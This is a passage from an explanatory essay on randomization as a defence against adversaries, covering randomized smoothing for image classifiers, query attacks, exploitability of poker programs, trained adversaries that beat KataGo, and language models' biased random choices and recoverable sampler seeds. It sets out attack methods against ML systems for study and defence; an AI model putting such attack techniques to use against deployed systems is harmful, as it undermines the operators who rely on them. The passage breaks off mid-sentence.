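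σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. With p = 0.99 it is 0.58, which would cover the L₂ limit of 0.5 used in the LINAC tests.

Altering the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies labelled "truck" can't change much. The formula covers the worst case, in which the attacker moves the cloud straight towards the copies the model gets wrong.

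The attacker may know the model, the picture and σ, because the guarantee doesn't depend on hiding any of them. The ideal smoothed classifier is deterministic, since it takes the majority vote over all possible noise. A real system has to estimate that majority from a random sample. Lucas and colleagues point out that the certificate no longer holds if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it, because the attacker can look for a picture on which those particular samples give the wrong majority. Knowing the seed hardly helped in their experiments, but a better attack remains possible. As in the minimax theorem, the noise distribution can be public if the system draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the picture.

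Voting also limits what the attacker gains from repetition. Suppose each noisy copy gets the right label with probability 0.9. A system that uses one copy is right 20 times in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A majority of five copies is wrong about 0.86% of the time, so it is right 20 times in a row with probability 84%. Larger votes do better because their results depend less on the random noise. Even so, when Lucas and colleagues resubmitted ordinary test pictures, smoothing with 100 copies did slightly worse than its fixed-noise version.

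### One try or many

Some theorems also favour random classifiers. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the inputs are points on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to class A. Another quarter are at −1 and the last quarter at 1, and both of these groups belong to class B. The attacker can move any point by up to 1.

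One classifier assigns everything below −1/2 to B, and the other assigns everything above 1/2 to B. Each gets a quarter of the points wrong without an attack and all of them wrong with one. If the system tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still move the B points to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. But he has to move each A point either left or right, and either move fools only one classifier. The error rate under attack is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 75%, instead of 100%.

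Meunier and colleagues also prove a version of the minimax theorem for games between a classifier and an attacker, so the defender loses nothing by revealing a random classifier's odds before the attacker moves. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues had already shown that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better when each faces the best attack against it. Their theorem assumes a penalty for attacking, so the attacker doesn't alter pictures for no reason.

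In a test on CIFAR-10, a mixture had an 80% chance of using a classifier hardened against attacks and a 20% chance of using a second classifier, trained on the pictures that fooled the first. The mixture got 55% of altered pictures right, against 42% for a hardened classifier alone. The attacker knew the odds and could compute the average exactly, so the mixture's advantage didn't come from poor sampling by the attacker.

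These results don't contradict Lucas and colleagues, because the theorems concern the average error on a single draw, whereas the Nag Factor measures whether at least one of many draws goes wrong. In the example with points on a line, an attacker who gets five tries at each A point, with a new coin toss each time, succeeds at least once with probability 31/32. This raises the error rate to 98% and removes nearly all the benefit of the coin.

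The CIFAR-10 mixture could be even worse against repeated attempts. Its second classifier wasn't trained against attacks aimed at itself, so it is probably easy to fool. An attacker could prepare a picture for that classifier and keep submitting it. The chance that the system uses the weak classifier at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The mixing odds that are best against a single try can therefore be bad when the system allows many. If the attacker needs only one success, every classifier in the mixture has to be strong by itself.

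### Attackers with a limited number of queries

Often the attacker doesn't have the weights and can only query a service that returns a score for each label. The Square attack, for example, adds random squares of colour to a picture and keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct label. Randomness in the scores makes it harder for the attacker to tell which changes help.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all of the model's raw scores by one random number m, drawn anew for each query. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same and resubmitting a picture can't produce a different label. But the probabilities can change greatly between queries. If two labels have probabilities of 60% and 30%, their ratio is 2, and m = 10 raises it to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

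The Square attack, limited to 10,000 queries, fooled one undefended CIFAR-10 model on every picture, but succeeded on 43% with m between 0.5 and 1,000. Dashtbani and colleagues then let the attacker repeat each query k times and average the scores, a version of EOT that needs no access to the model. Across the three ranges of m they tried, success rose from 36–40% at k = 1 to 43–55% at k = 10. In a further experiment, the success rate was 62–76% with k between 25 and 100. They concede that an attacker with enough repeated observations could cancel out the randomness, though the extra queries would cost more and be easier to detect.

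An attacker may not need to average. Suppose the raw scores are 5, 3 and 1. The gaps between the top score and the other two are 2 and 4. Multiplying the scores by m changes both gaps, but their ratio stays at 1/2. An attacker who sees the scaled scores can try to lower this ratio, which reaches zero when the top two labels tie. The experiments with averaging did not test this attack.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) also changes the scores but not the label. It alters the margin, the gap between the top two scores, which the attacker is trying to shrink. The main experiments divide the possible margins into intervals of length 6. If the true margin is u above the start of its interval, the system reports a margin either 1.8 + 0.7u or 1.8 − 0.3u above the start. As the attacker shrinks the true margin within an interval, the first figure falls and the second rises, so he can't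 easily tell which changes to keep.

The system can choose between the formulas at random, or by a fixed rule that depends on the true margin. Fu and colleagues prefer the fixed rule, because an attacker can repeat a query to the random version until he has seen both answers. The larger answer always comes from the first formula, so he can search for inputs that lower it. Seeing both answers takes three queries on average when the formulas are equally likely, because after the first answer each further query has an even chance of producing the other. Fu and colleagues give the average as five.

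The fixed and random versions did about equally well against the four attack tactics tested. On one ImageNet model, the lowest accuracy under any tactic was 60.9% with the fixed rule and 61.3% with the random one, compared with 1.6% for the undefended model. None of the tactics took advantage of repeated queries.

However, neither version would work if its design were published. The reported margin is always in the same interval as the true one, and only the first formula gives results more than 1.8 above the start of that interval. Anyone who knows the numbers can therefore calculate the true margin from a single answer. For example, a true margin of 4 is reported as either 4.6 or 0.6, and the attacker can recover it by computing (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4 or (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. The defence depends on keeping a few design settings secret, and the four tactics did not use those settings.

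### Deriving the noise from the input

Cryptography offers a way to stop an attacker from resubmitting the same picture without making the noise predictable. The system keeps a secret key K and computes the noise for input x as

r = F(K, x),

where F is a pseudorandom function like the one that protects hash tables. The output of F serves as a seed, and a generator stretches it into as much noise as the model needs. The same picture always gets the same noise and therefore the same answer. For a picture the system hasn't seen before, the noise looks like a new random draw to anyone without the key.

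*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gets consistent answers in another way, by fixing a set of random strings in advance and using them for every input. It proves that with enough strings, the resulting deterministic classifier will very probably do about as well under attack as the random one. One reason it gives for this approach is that a system making critical decisions should always give the same input the same label. But reusing the strings makes them a fixed key, whereas F gives each picture its own noise.

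Neither method stops an attacker who uses EOT, because he averages over noise that he draws himself. With F, he can also get around the ban on repetition by changing the picture slightly. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so changing one value by one step gives him thousands of variants that look the same to a person, and each gets new noise. If the system is right 95% of the time on each variant, its chance of getting all 20 of 20 variants right is again 36%. The attacker can also average scores over a hundred near-copies instead of a hundred repeats.

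An attacker who tries many variants of a picture needs only one to get through, because they all show the same truck. A keyed Bloom filter doesn't have this problem, because each address that passes by mistake is useful only by itself.

The system could round the colour values before it computes the noise, so that similar pictures share a draw, but a small change can still push a value across a rounding boundary. If the bands are 16 steps wide and the attacker moves every value by one step, each value has about a 1 in 16 chance of crossing into another band. With 3,072 values, at least one will almost certainly cross, which changes the noise completely. The designer could instead compute the noise from a much coarser summary of the picture, such as a few features that small changes rarely affect. Large groups of similar pictures would then share one draw, and the attacker could study each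 group as if its noise were a fixed key.

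## Poker and Go programs: what randomness covers and what it leaves exposed

Robustness figures for image classifiers depend on which attacks the testers thought of, and stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered the figures. For one popular form of poker, researchers have instead calculated the most that any opponent could win against a published strategy. Programs for larger games have no such guarantee, and opponents have beaten some very strong programs without predicting any of their random choices.

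### Cepheus

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is poker for two players with fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two private cards, and the players share five others, which appear over four rounds of betting. Good players have to mix their actions. If a player bet only when her cards were strong, her opponent would fold whenever she bet, so she sometimes has to bet with weak cards too.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the game. Their program, Cepheus, plays from a table that gives the probability of folding, calling or raising in every situation a player can face. There are 3.19 × 10¹⁴ such situations, or 1.38 × 10¹³ if one counts equivalent ones only once, such as hands that differ only in their suits.

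The team computed the table by having the program play against itself. For every action in every situation, the program keeps a running total of its *regret*, which is how much more it would have won by always choosing that action there. It then picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, it calls three quarters of the time and raises one quarter. As play continues, the average of its strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium. The team's version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so an action that did badly early can return as soon as it becomes useful. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors, according to *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015).

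The team then measured how much a best-responding opponent could win from Cepheus. This opponent knows the whole table but not Cepheus's cards or random draws. At each decision, he considers every hand Cepheus could hold, weights it by how likely Cepheus was to have played that hand this way, and takes the action with the highest average payoff. In an extended version of the article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) give his advantage as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet that serves as the unit of stakes. If it is $10, he would gain about one cent a hand on average.

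A perfect opponent would also need a long time to notice his advantage over Cepheus. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. With an edge of one thousandth of a big blind per hand, he would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over that lifetime, but luck typically moves the total by about 39,000, so Cepheus would still have a 1 in 20 chance of finishing ahead. Bowling and colleagues therefore chose that edge as their threshold for calling the game essentially solved.

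This is why publishing the strategy is nearly harmless. The team put Cepheus on a website where anyone could inspect its odds and play against it. Over two years, visitors played more than 3.5 million games, and Cepheus won an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per game. Even the best fifth of the regular players lost an average of 87 thousandths per game. These results are much weaker evidence than the calculation, since most visitors quit before finishing one 100-game match.

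Cepheus's random numbers still have to be kept secret, as do its cards. Suppose it bets a certain weak hand 30% of the time. An opponent who knew the random number behind a bet could look up whether Cepheus would have bet that hand on that number, and do the same for every other hand. He could then rule out the hands it would not have bet, whereas the published table alone gives him only probabilities.

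### Why matches didn't reveal the weaknesses

Before 2011, nobody could calculate exploitability for a game of this size, so researchers compared programs by having them play each other. Once they could calculate it, they found that the top programs differed widely in exploitability, even though they had been beating each other by only tiny margins.

Polaris, which narrowly beat professional players in 2008, had an exploitability of 235 thousandths of a big blind per game, meaning that its worst possible opponent would win that much on average. Bowling and colleagues found that it lost only 22 thousandths per game to Cepheus, a nearly perfect player. Hyperborean 2009 looked slightly better against Cepheus, losing 19 thousandths per game, although its exploitability was 441 thousandths, almost twice that of Polaris.

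Like a 50/50 player in matching pennies, Cepheus doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it can leave the opponent's weaknesses largely unexploited. Testers who want to find a player's weaknesses need an opponent designed to exploit them.

### No-limit poker and local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The version used in an annual computer competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for anyone to have computed a best response to a whole strategy. The leading programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a simplified game. They grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and found nearly optimal probabilities for each action in that game. In a real match, they looked up the most similar situation in the simplified game and picked an action at random according to its probabilities.

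In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), Lisý and Bowling tested such programs with an attacker called *local best response*. It can look up how likely the program is to take each action with any hand, but it can't see the program's cards or random draws. It starts by treating every possible private hand as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it. If the program raises 80% of the time with aces and 10% with a weak hand, a raise multiplies the odds of aces over the weak hand by eight.

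The attacker then chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. For each bet, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often its own hand would win if the program stayed in, assuming that nobody bets again. This strategy looks only one action ahead, but it is legal poker, so a perfect opponent must do at least as well. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

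A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The four competition programs did much worse:

| Program | Highest measured loss per hand (thousandths of a big blind) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in each match between the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in their match but lost more than Act1 did to local best response.

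All these programs could choose actions at random, and the attacker never learned a choice in advance, but it won because the programs used the wrong probabilities. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the grouping of hands. When they limited the attacker to bet sizes included in the Hyperborean programs' simplified games, it won about as much as it did with 56 sizes. A program that puts two different hands in one group has to play them the same way, and an opponent who distinguishes between them can profit.

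They also tested a program that did not group hands but considered only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all its chips. Against this program, local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when limited to those two bets. A full best response, which could be computed in this smaller game, would have won 90. When local best response could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. A tester who tried only the original two sizes would have seen the attack fail and could have missed that the program was exploitable with those bets and far more so with others.

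Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition, used *purification* to fit within the competition's disk limit. Purification replaces a set of probabilities over several actions with a single action. Lisý and Bowling expected this to make the program highly exploitable, but did not test it. Giving up this randomness evidently did not stop it from beating opponents that did not search for its weaknesses.

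### A trained opponent for KataGo

The difference between bad judgement and predictability is even clearer in Go than in poker. Both players see the whole board and the game involves no chance, so a perfect player could always play the same move in the same position without losing anything. If an opponent can reliably beat a Go program, the program is playing bad moves, and making them unpredictable is not enough to fix that.

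KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the version of KataGo they attacked was stronger than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

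Researchers trained a separate program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As its results improved, it moved from weak early versions of KataGo to stronger ones that used more search.

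The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo against such passes, and the adversary lost every game. But when they trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule, it learned a different strategy that still worked after they removed the rule.

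This second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

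The adversary plays Go badly. It lost to an amateur on the research team and ranked at about novice level on a public server. Training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, though an earlier version trained with 7.6% won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

A Go expert on the team studied its games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

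The trained adversary transferred less well, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Some of its skill was specific to KataGo, because it was still predicting KataGo's replies when it played a different program. The human's success suggests that other programs share the underlying weakness.

### Adversarial training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of the time against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

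Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and built two more defended programs. One came from nine rounds in which they first trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's usual type was causing the problem. The table includes two of the earlier results for comparison:

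| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's strategy | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | ring | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10 million | ring | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | ring | 91% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | ring | 42% |
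| Vision transformer | 65,536 | ring | 78% |

In the "gift" strategy, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. In February 2024, its developers added examples of this attack and the newest ring attack to the training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger rings and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

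The defences made attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary games, of which the original KataGo won 66% against it when both had 4,096 visits.

Learning to resist one fixed adversary took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. But the defender did not learn a general rule about rings. It could fail again when the adversary changed the ring's size or the stones inside it, although an amateur would find each version easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024.

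### Would a different seed have helped?

KataGo already made random choices in these games. After its search, it draws a move with probability proportional to

(number of visits to the move)^(1/τ),

where τ, the *temperature*, controls how random the choice is. In settings that Tseng and colleagues chose to resemble their test games, τ is 0.5 early in the game and 0.1 later. If one move has 600 visits and another has 400, KataGo plays the more visited move about 69% of the time at the early setting and 98% at the later one. It also gives its network a randomly rotated or reflected view of the board.

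The adversary's 97.3% success rate is therefore an average over many random variations in KataGo's play. The expert's games are further evidence that the attack doesn't depend on particular replies, because he followed a plan and adjusted it as he went.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, but additional randomness was not one of them, so we can only infer that it would not have solved the problem. It would be expected to fail because the random draw depends on the same evaluation that is at fault. KataGo gives more visits to the moves it rates highly, so if its evaluation misses the danger to the ring, few visits go to the moves that would save it. A new seed changes which of the highly rated moves KataGo plays, but doesn't raise its rating of the saving move.

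More search didn't reliably correct the ratings either. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, each at the last moment when it could still have won. They then gave it a billion visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

Having the program play a completely random move now and then would rarely help. Suppose there are 200 legal moves, only one of them saves the ring, and the program plays a random move once every 20 turns. Its chance of saving the ring by luck is 1 in 4,000 per turn. Even if the ring can be saved at any point over 20 turns, the total chance is about 0.5%. In a game where the program makes 125 moves, about six would be random, which would be disastrous against a strong player.

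Switching between different programs might help more. If the designer secretly chose KataGo or Leela Zero with equal odds for each game, the adversary trained only on KataGo would win about 97% of its games against KataGo and 6% against Leela Zero, or roughly 52% overall, going by the rates in the separate tests. But the design is public, so an attacker could train against both, and the expert has already beaten both with the same plan. Random switching protects against weaknesses that the programs don't share, as it did for the image models, but KataGo and Leela Zero both appear to be vulnerable to rings.

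### Attacks on agents in 2026

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an attacker who removes some of the legal actions of an agent trained by self-play before it chooses. The agents played Leduc poker, a small game used in research, and larger versions with up to 5,531 situations for the agent under attack. In the largest version, the attack lowered the agent's average result from −0.09 per hand to −3.00, while removing actions at random lowered it only to −0.63.

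The attack in those experiments could depend on the agent's private cards. In ordinary Leduc poker, Kujur also tried an attacker who saw only the public card and the betting. The agent then averaged −1.71, still clearly worse than the −0.98 it averaged when actions disappeared at random. In a medium-sized version, continued training under the attack did not restore the agent's performance.

These losses don't measure exploitability in the usual sense, because the attacker changes the rules as well as playing the game. But a real opponent might be able to change the rules too, and the published odds are optimal only for the actions the designer assumed would be available. If a smuggler blocks the road to the north gate, the patrol program has only one gate left to choose, and keeping the seed secret doesn't help.

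Testing for exploitability has also spread to faster games. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) includes a benchmark called FightLadder, built on two-player fighting games. It compares how agents do against each other and tests how well trained agents resist exploitation. Poker had already shown why both tests are necessary, since Polaris and Hyperborean 2009 did about equally well against Cepheus.

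### Bounding exploitability

A trained adversary can prove that a program is exploitable, but the adversary's failure doesn't prove that the program is safe. Local best response lost to a poker program that a full best response could beat, and the original Go adversary failed against versions of KataGo that later adversaries defeated. To get an upper bound on how much any opponent could win, a tester has to account for every possible opponent, as the calculation for Cepheus did.

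That calculation was possible partly because the game is small enough. Computing a best response means considering everything the opponent might do and every hand the program might hold. The game has 1.38 × 10¹³ distinct situations, so the calculation took a cluster of computers and a method that exploited the game's structure. Go, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and no-limit poker are both far too large for an exhaustive calculation.

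The payoffs also have to be known. In poker they are chips, but the police at Los Angeles airport had only experts' estimates. The rules have to be known too, as Kujur's experiments show. To work out what each action reveals, the tester also needs the program's odds in every situation, including with hands it doesn't currently hold. Publishing the design makes this much easier.

All of this may be feasible for a patrol with a handful of gates, but not for a camera that decides whether a vehicle is a truck, because nobody can list everything a smuggler might do to the vehicle's appearance. Testers of the camera can only search for successful attacks and record how much effort each one took. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at a given rate. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on that figure. For an 81% win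 rate against the nine-round program at 512 visits, the limit is about 5% of the computing that went into the program. Someone could lower it at any time by finding an attack that needs less computing, just as a better codebreaking method lowers the estimated work needed to break a cipher.

A bound found by solving a simplified version of a problem holds in practice only if the real system prevents opponents from doing anything the simplified model leaves out. For example, the bound for the no-limit poker program that modeled only two bet sizes held only while its opponent used those sizes.

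## Language models: sampling seeds, biased choices and secret strings

Cepheus plays from a published table that lists the odds of every action. A language model also chooses at random, but it chooses the next piece of text, using odds learned in training. These odds can be far from the ones its operators want, and an opponent can measure them by asking the same question many times.

### Where the seed acts

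A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of producing each token. The neural network first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which determines the token's probability. A sampler then picks a token using pseudorandom numbers computed from a seed. In one common method, the probabilities divide the range from 0 to 1. If "north" has a probability of 0.7 and "south" 0.3, a number below 0.7 selects "north" and any other selects "south". The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

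Once the weights, prompt and settings are public, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the output comes from the seed. When Karvonen and colleagues reran models with the same seed on other computers, more than 98% of the tokens matched. The rest differed because of rounding errors, which a designer shouldn't rely on for secrecy.

Keeping the seed secret stops an opponent from predicting each draw, but the weights and the prompt still determine the odds. Suppose a language model chooses the gate for the police patrol and picks north 97% of the time. A smuggler who goes south every day averages 0.97 crates, compared with 0.67 if the patrol used its best odds, and changing the seed doesn't affect his average. If he can query the same model, he can estimate the odds without the weights. Running the same prompt a thousand times would give him the odds to within about three percentage points.

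Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The seed then affects every token of the reasoning, and the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it. Nobody can calculate that sum exactly, but repeated sampling estimates it as easily as when a model answers directly.

A sampler seed is easy to replace, but opponents can sometimes extract it, so it may fail one of Carlini and colleagues' two tests for a secret. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that someone who has the model and knows its settings can recover a 32-bit seed from the model's text, with up to 100% success from 300 tokens. If an agent drew a month of decisions from one such seed, an opponent could use its first page of text to predict the later decisions. The agent needs a seed of at least 128 bits and a cryptographic generator.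 A longer seed alone would not be enough in the popular program llama.cpp, because it uses the Mersenne Twister, a generator for simulations rather than cryptography.

### Asking a model to choose at random

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for several kinds of random value, 200 times each. It answered 42 in 78% of replies when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% when the range was 1 to 10. Its coin flips were heads 85% of the time. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. Models from five other families also gave certain answers disproportionately often, though mostly different ones.

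Newer models make a similar mistake in a task much like the patrol scheduler's. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect. The prompt told them to give each server an equal chance, so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit them. With equal odds, an attack on any server succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, the models chose at least one server so rarely that an attacker who knew how often they chose each one would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

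Language models also struggle to randomize with uneven odds. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. At 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and as the requested probability passed 50%, they switched to answering "1" nearly every time. An opponent could exploit such a model about as easily as one that doesn't try to randomize. The problem extends well beyond two-way choices. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, and ten of the 11 failed on every distribution when each number came from a separate request.

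Raising the temperature, a setting that KataGo also has, is not always enough to correct biased choices. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. For some of the distributions that Jang and colleagues requested, the scores of GPT-4o's top two answers differed by 14. At a temperature of 1, that makes the top answer e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the second. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 16.5, but the service allows at most 2. When Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as far as 10 on models that permit it, the choices were still biased, and the models often failed to answer in the required format.

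Part of the bias comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured how much of the probability a model puts on the wrong answers. The raw version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, already misplaced 20% on average over five tasks, and the assistant version misplaced 54%. A version trained further, mainly on code and not on following instructions, misplaced 17%. In the OLMo-2 family, the share rose at each of three stages of assistant training, from 24% to 44%.

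The bias can also depend on how a game is going. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Every aligned model became more predictable in some rounds than the base models ever did, especially after a win or a tie. An opponent who tracked the results would know when a guess was more likely to be right.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

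Giving a bad answer to "choose at random" is a failure to carry out known odds. In a game, a model also has to work out the odds. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, separated the two tasks with a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The row player's prize is listed first. She wants to match, and the column player wants to differ. If she plays Top with probability p, he expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, and these are equal only at p = 1/2. Her best odds are therefore 50/50 whatever k is, because his prizes don't include k. As k rises, he should play Left less often, with probability 1/k.

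Foster tested six models, mostly the smaller, cheaper ones of late 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. With k = 8, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies after reasoning about the game. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human subjects also chose Top. But against a player who chooses Top 97% of the time, an opponent who always plays Right earns 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 1 = 1.97 on average, instead of 1.5.

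Foster read a sample of the replies. In all those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. One model wrote that it should toss a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Reasoning also made models worse at choosing actions with the probabilities given in the prompt. Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points when it reasoned first.

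Overall frequencies can hide this. With k = 2, Gemma 4 played Top exactly half the time as the row player, but only because Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. The model picked whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies, so a real system with a fixed prompt would have played the same action every time. If its operators secretly shuffled the list before every move, its choices would be unpredictable, but the randomness would come from the shuffle rather than the model. Shuffling also works only when every action should be equally likely.

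When models could see their earlier choices in a sequence of ten coin flips, five of the six got close to 50/50 by switching sides in 80% to 99% of consecutive flips. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences had exactly five heads and five tails, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences in 48. In matching pennies, an opponent who sees each move and bets on a switch would win an average of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 of the stake per round against a model that switches 80% of the time, and 0.98 against one that switches 99% of the time.

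### Seeds that the model writes itself

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a method from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, that needs no outside randomness. The model is told to write a random string first and then compute its choice from the string. In many replies, it adds up the characters' code numbers and takes a remainder. For rock-paper-scissors, the string "k7Q" has codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 3 leaves 0, which could stand for rock. The model no longer picks the action directly, so its preference for rock matters less, and small random differences between strings add up over many characters.

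The method worked well on models from 2024 and 2025. Misaki and Akiba measured the mismatch between the model's frequencies and the target, with 0 meaning an exact match. For a coin with 30% heads, the mismatch fell from 0.070 to 0.0015 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.117 to 0.010 for GPT-4o. A standard pseudorandom generator scored 0.0019 with the same number of tosses. Across five models and five tasks, the method helped in 24 of 25 comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 also used it in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns, and its average score was close to zero. It had lost when it tried to choose at random without the method.

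But those programs had only the record of moves, and a small bias would not show up in the matches, because a perfectly random player's score over 100 games typically varies by about eight points through luck. If the prompt and model are public, an opponent can run them thousands of times and look for any remaining bias. The string must also stay hidden until the opponent has moved, since anyone who reads it can repeat the calculation.

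Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked six models for random strings of 16 characters from a set of 95. None used the characters evenly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them. Using 29 characters would still allow up to 78 bits of randomness per string, compared with 105 for the full set. Repetition is a bigger problem. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

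Their remedy is to have the model write two strings and compare them character by character. Each comparison gives 1 if the first character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. If the model draws both characters independently with the same bias, either is equally likely to be higher, however strong the bias is. Ties count as 0, so the chance of a 1 is (1 − t)/2, where t is the chance of a tie. If t is 6%, the chance of a 1 is 47%. In 24 of 25 tests, this method came closer to the target than both the single string and a plain request. However, the model writes both strings in the same reply, so they may not be independent.

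All the randomness in these methods still comes from the sampler. Anyone who knows the sampler's seed can reproduce the string the model writes, even though it looks random. A system with real opponents doesn't need these methods, because it can use the computer's random number generator directly.

### Drawing outside the model

The simpler fix is to have ordinary software draw the action at random and tell the model to carry it out. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down a distribution instead of drawing from it, only about 3% of the probability was in the wrong place. The software can therefore take the probabilities from the model or, better, from a published calculation.

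Giving the model a random number and leaving the rest to it is less reliable. Foster let the six models request random numbers between 0 and 1. The errors in this table are average differences, in percentage points, from odds that the prompt stated. The last two columns are about the game, where the models had to find the odds themselves:

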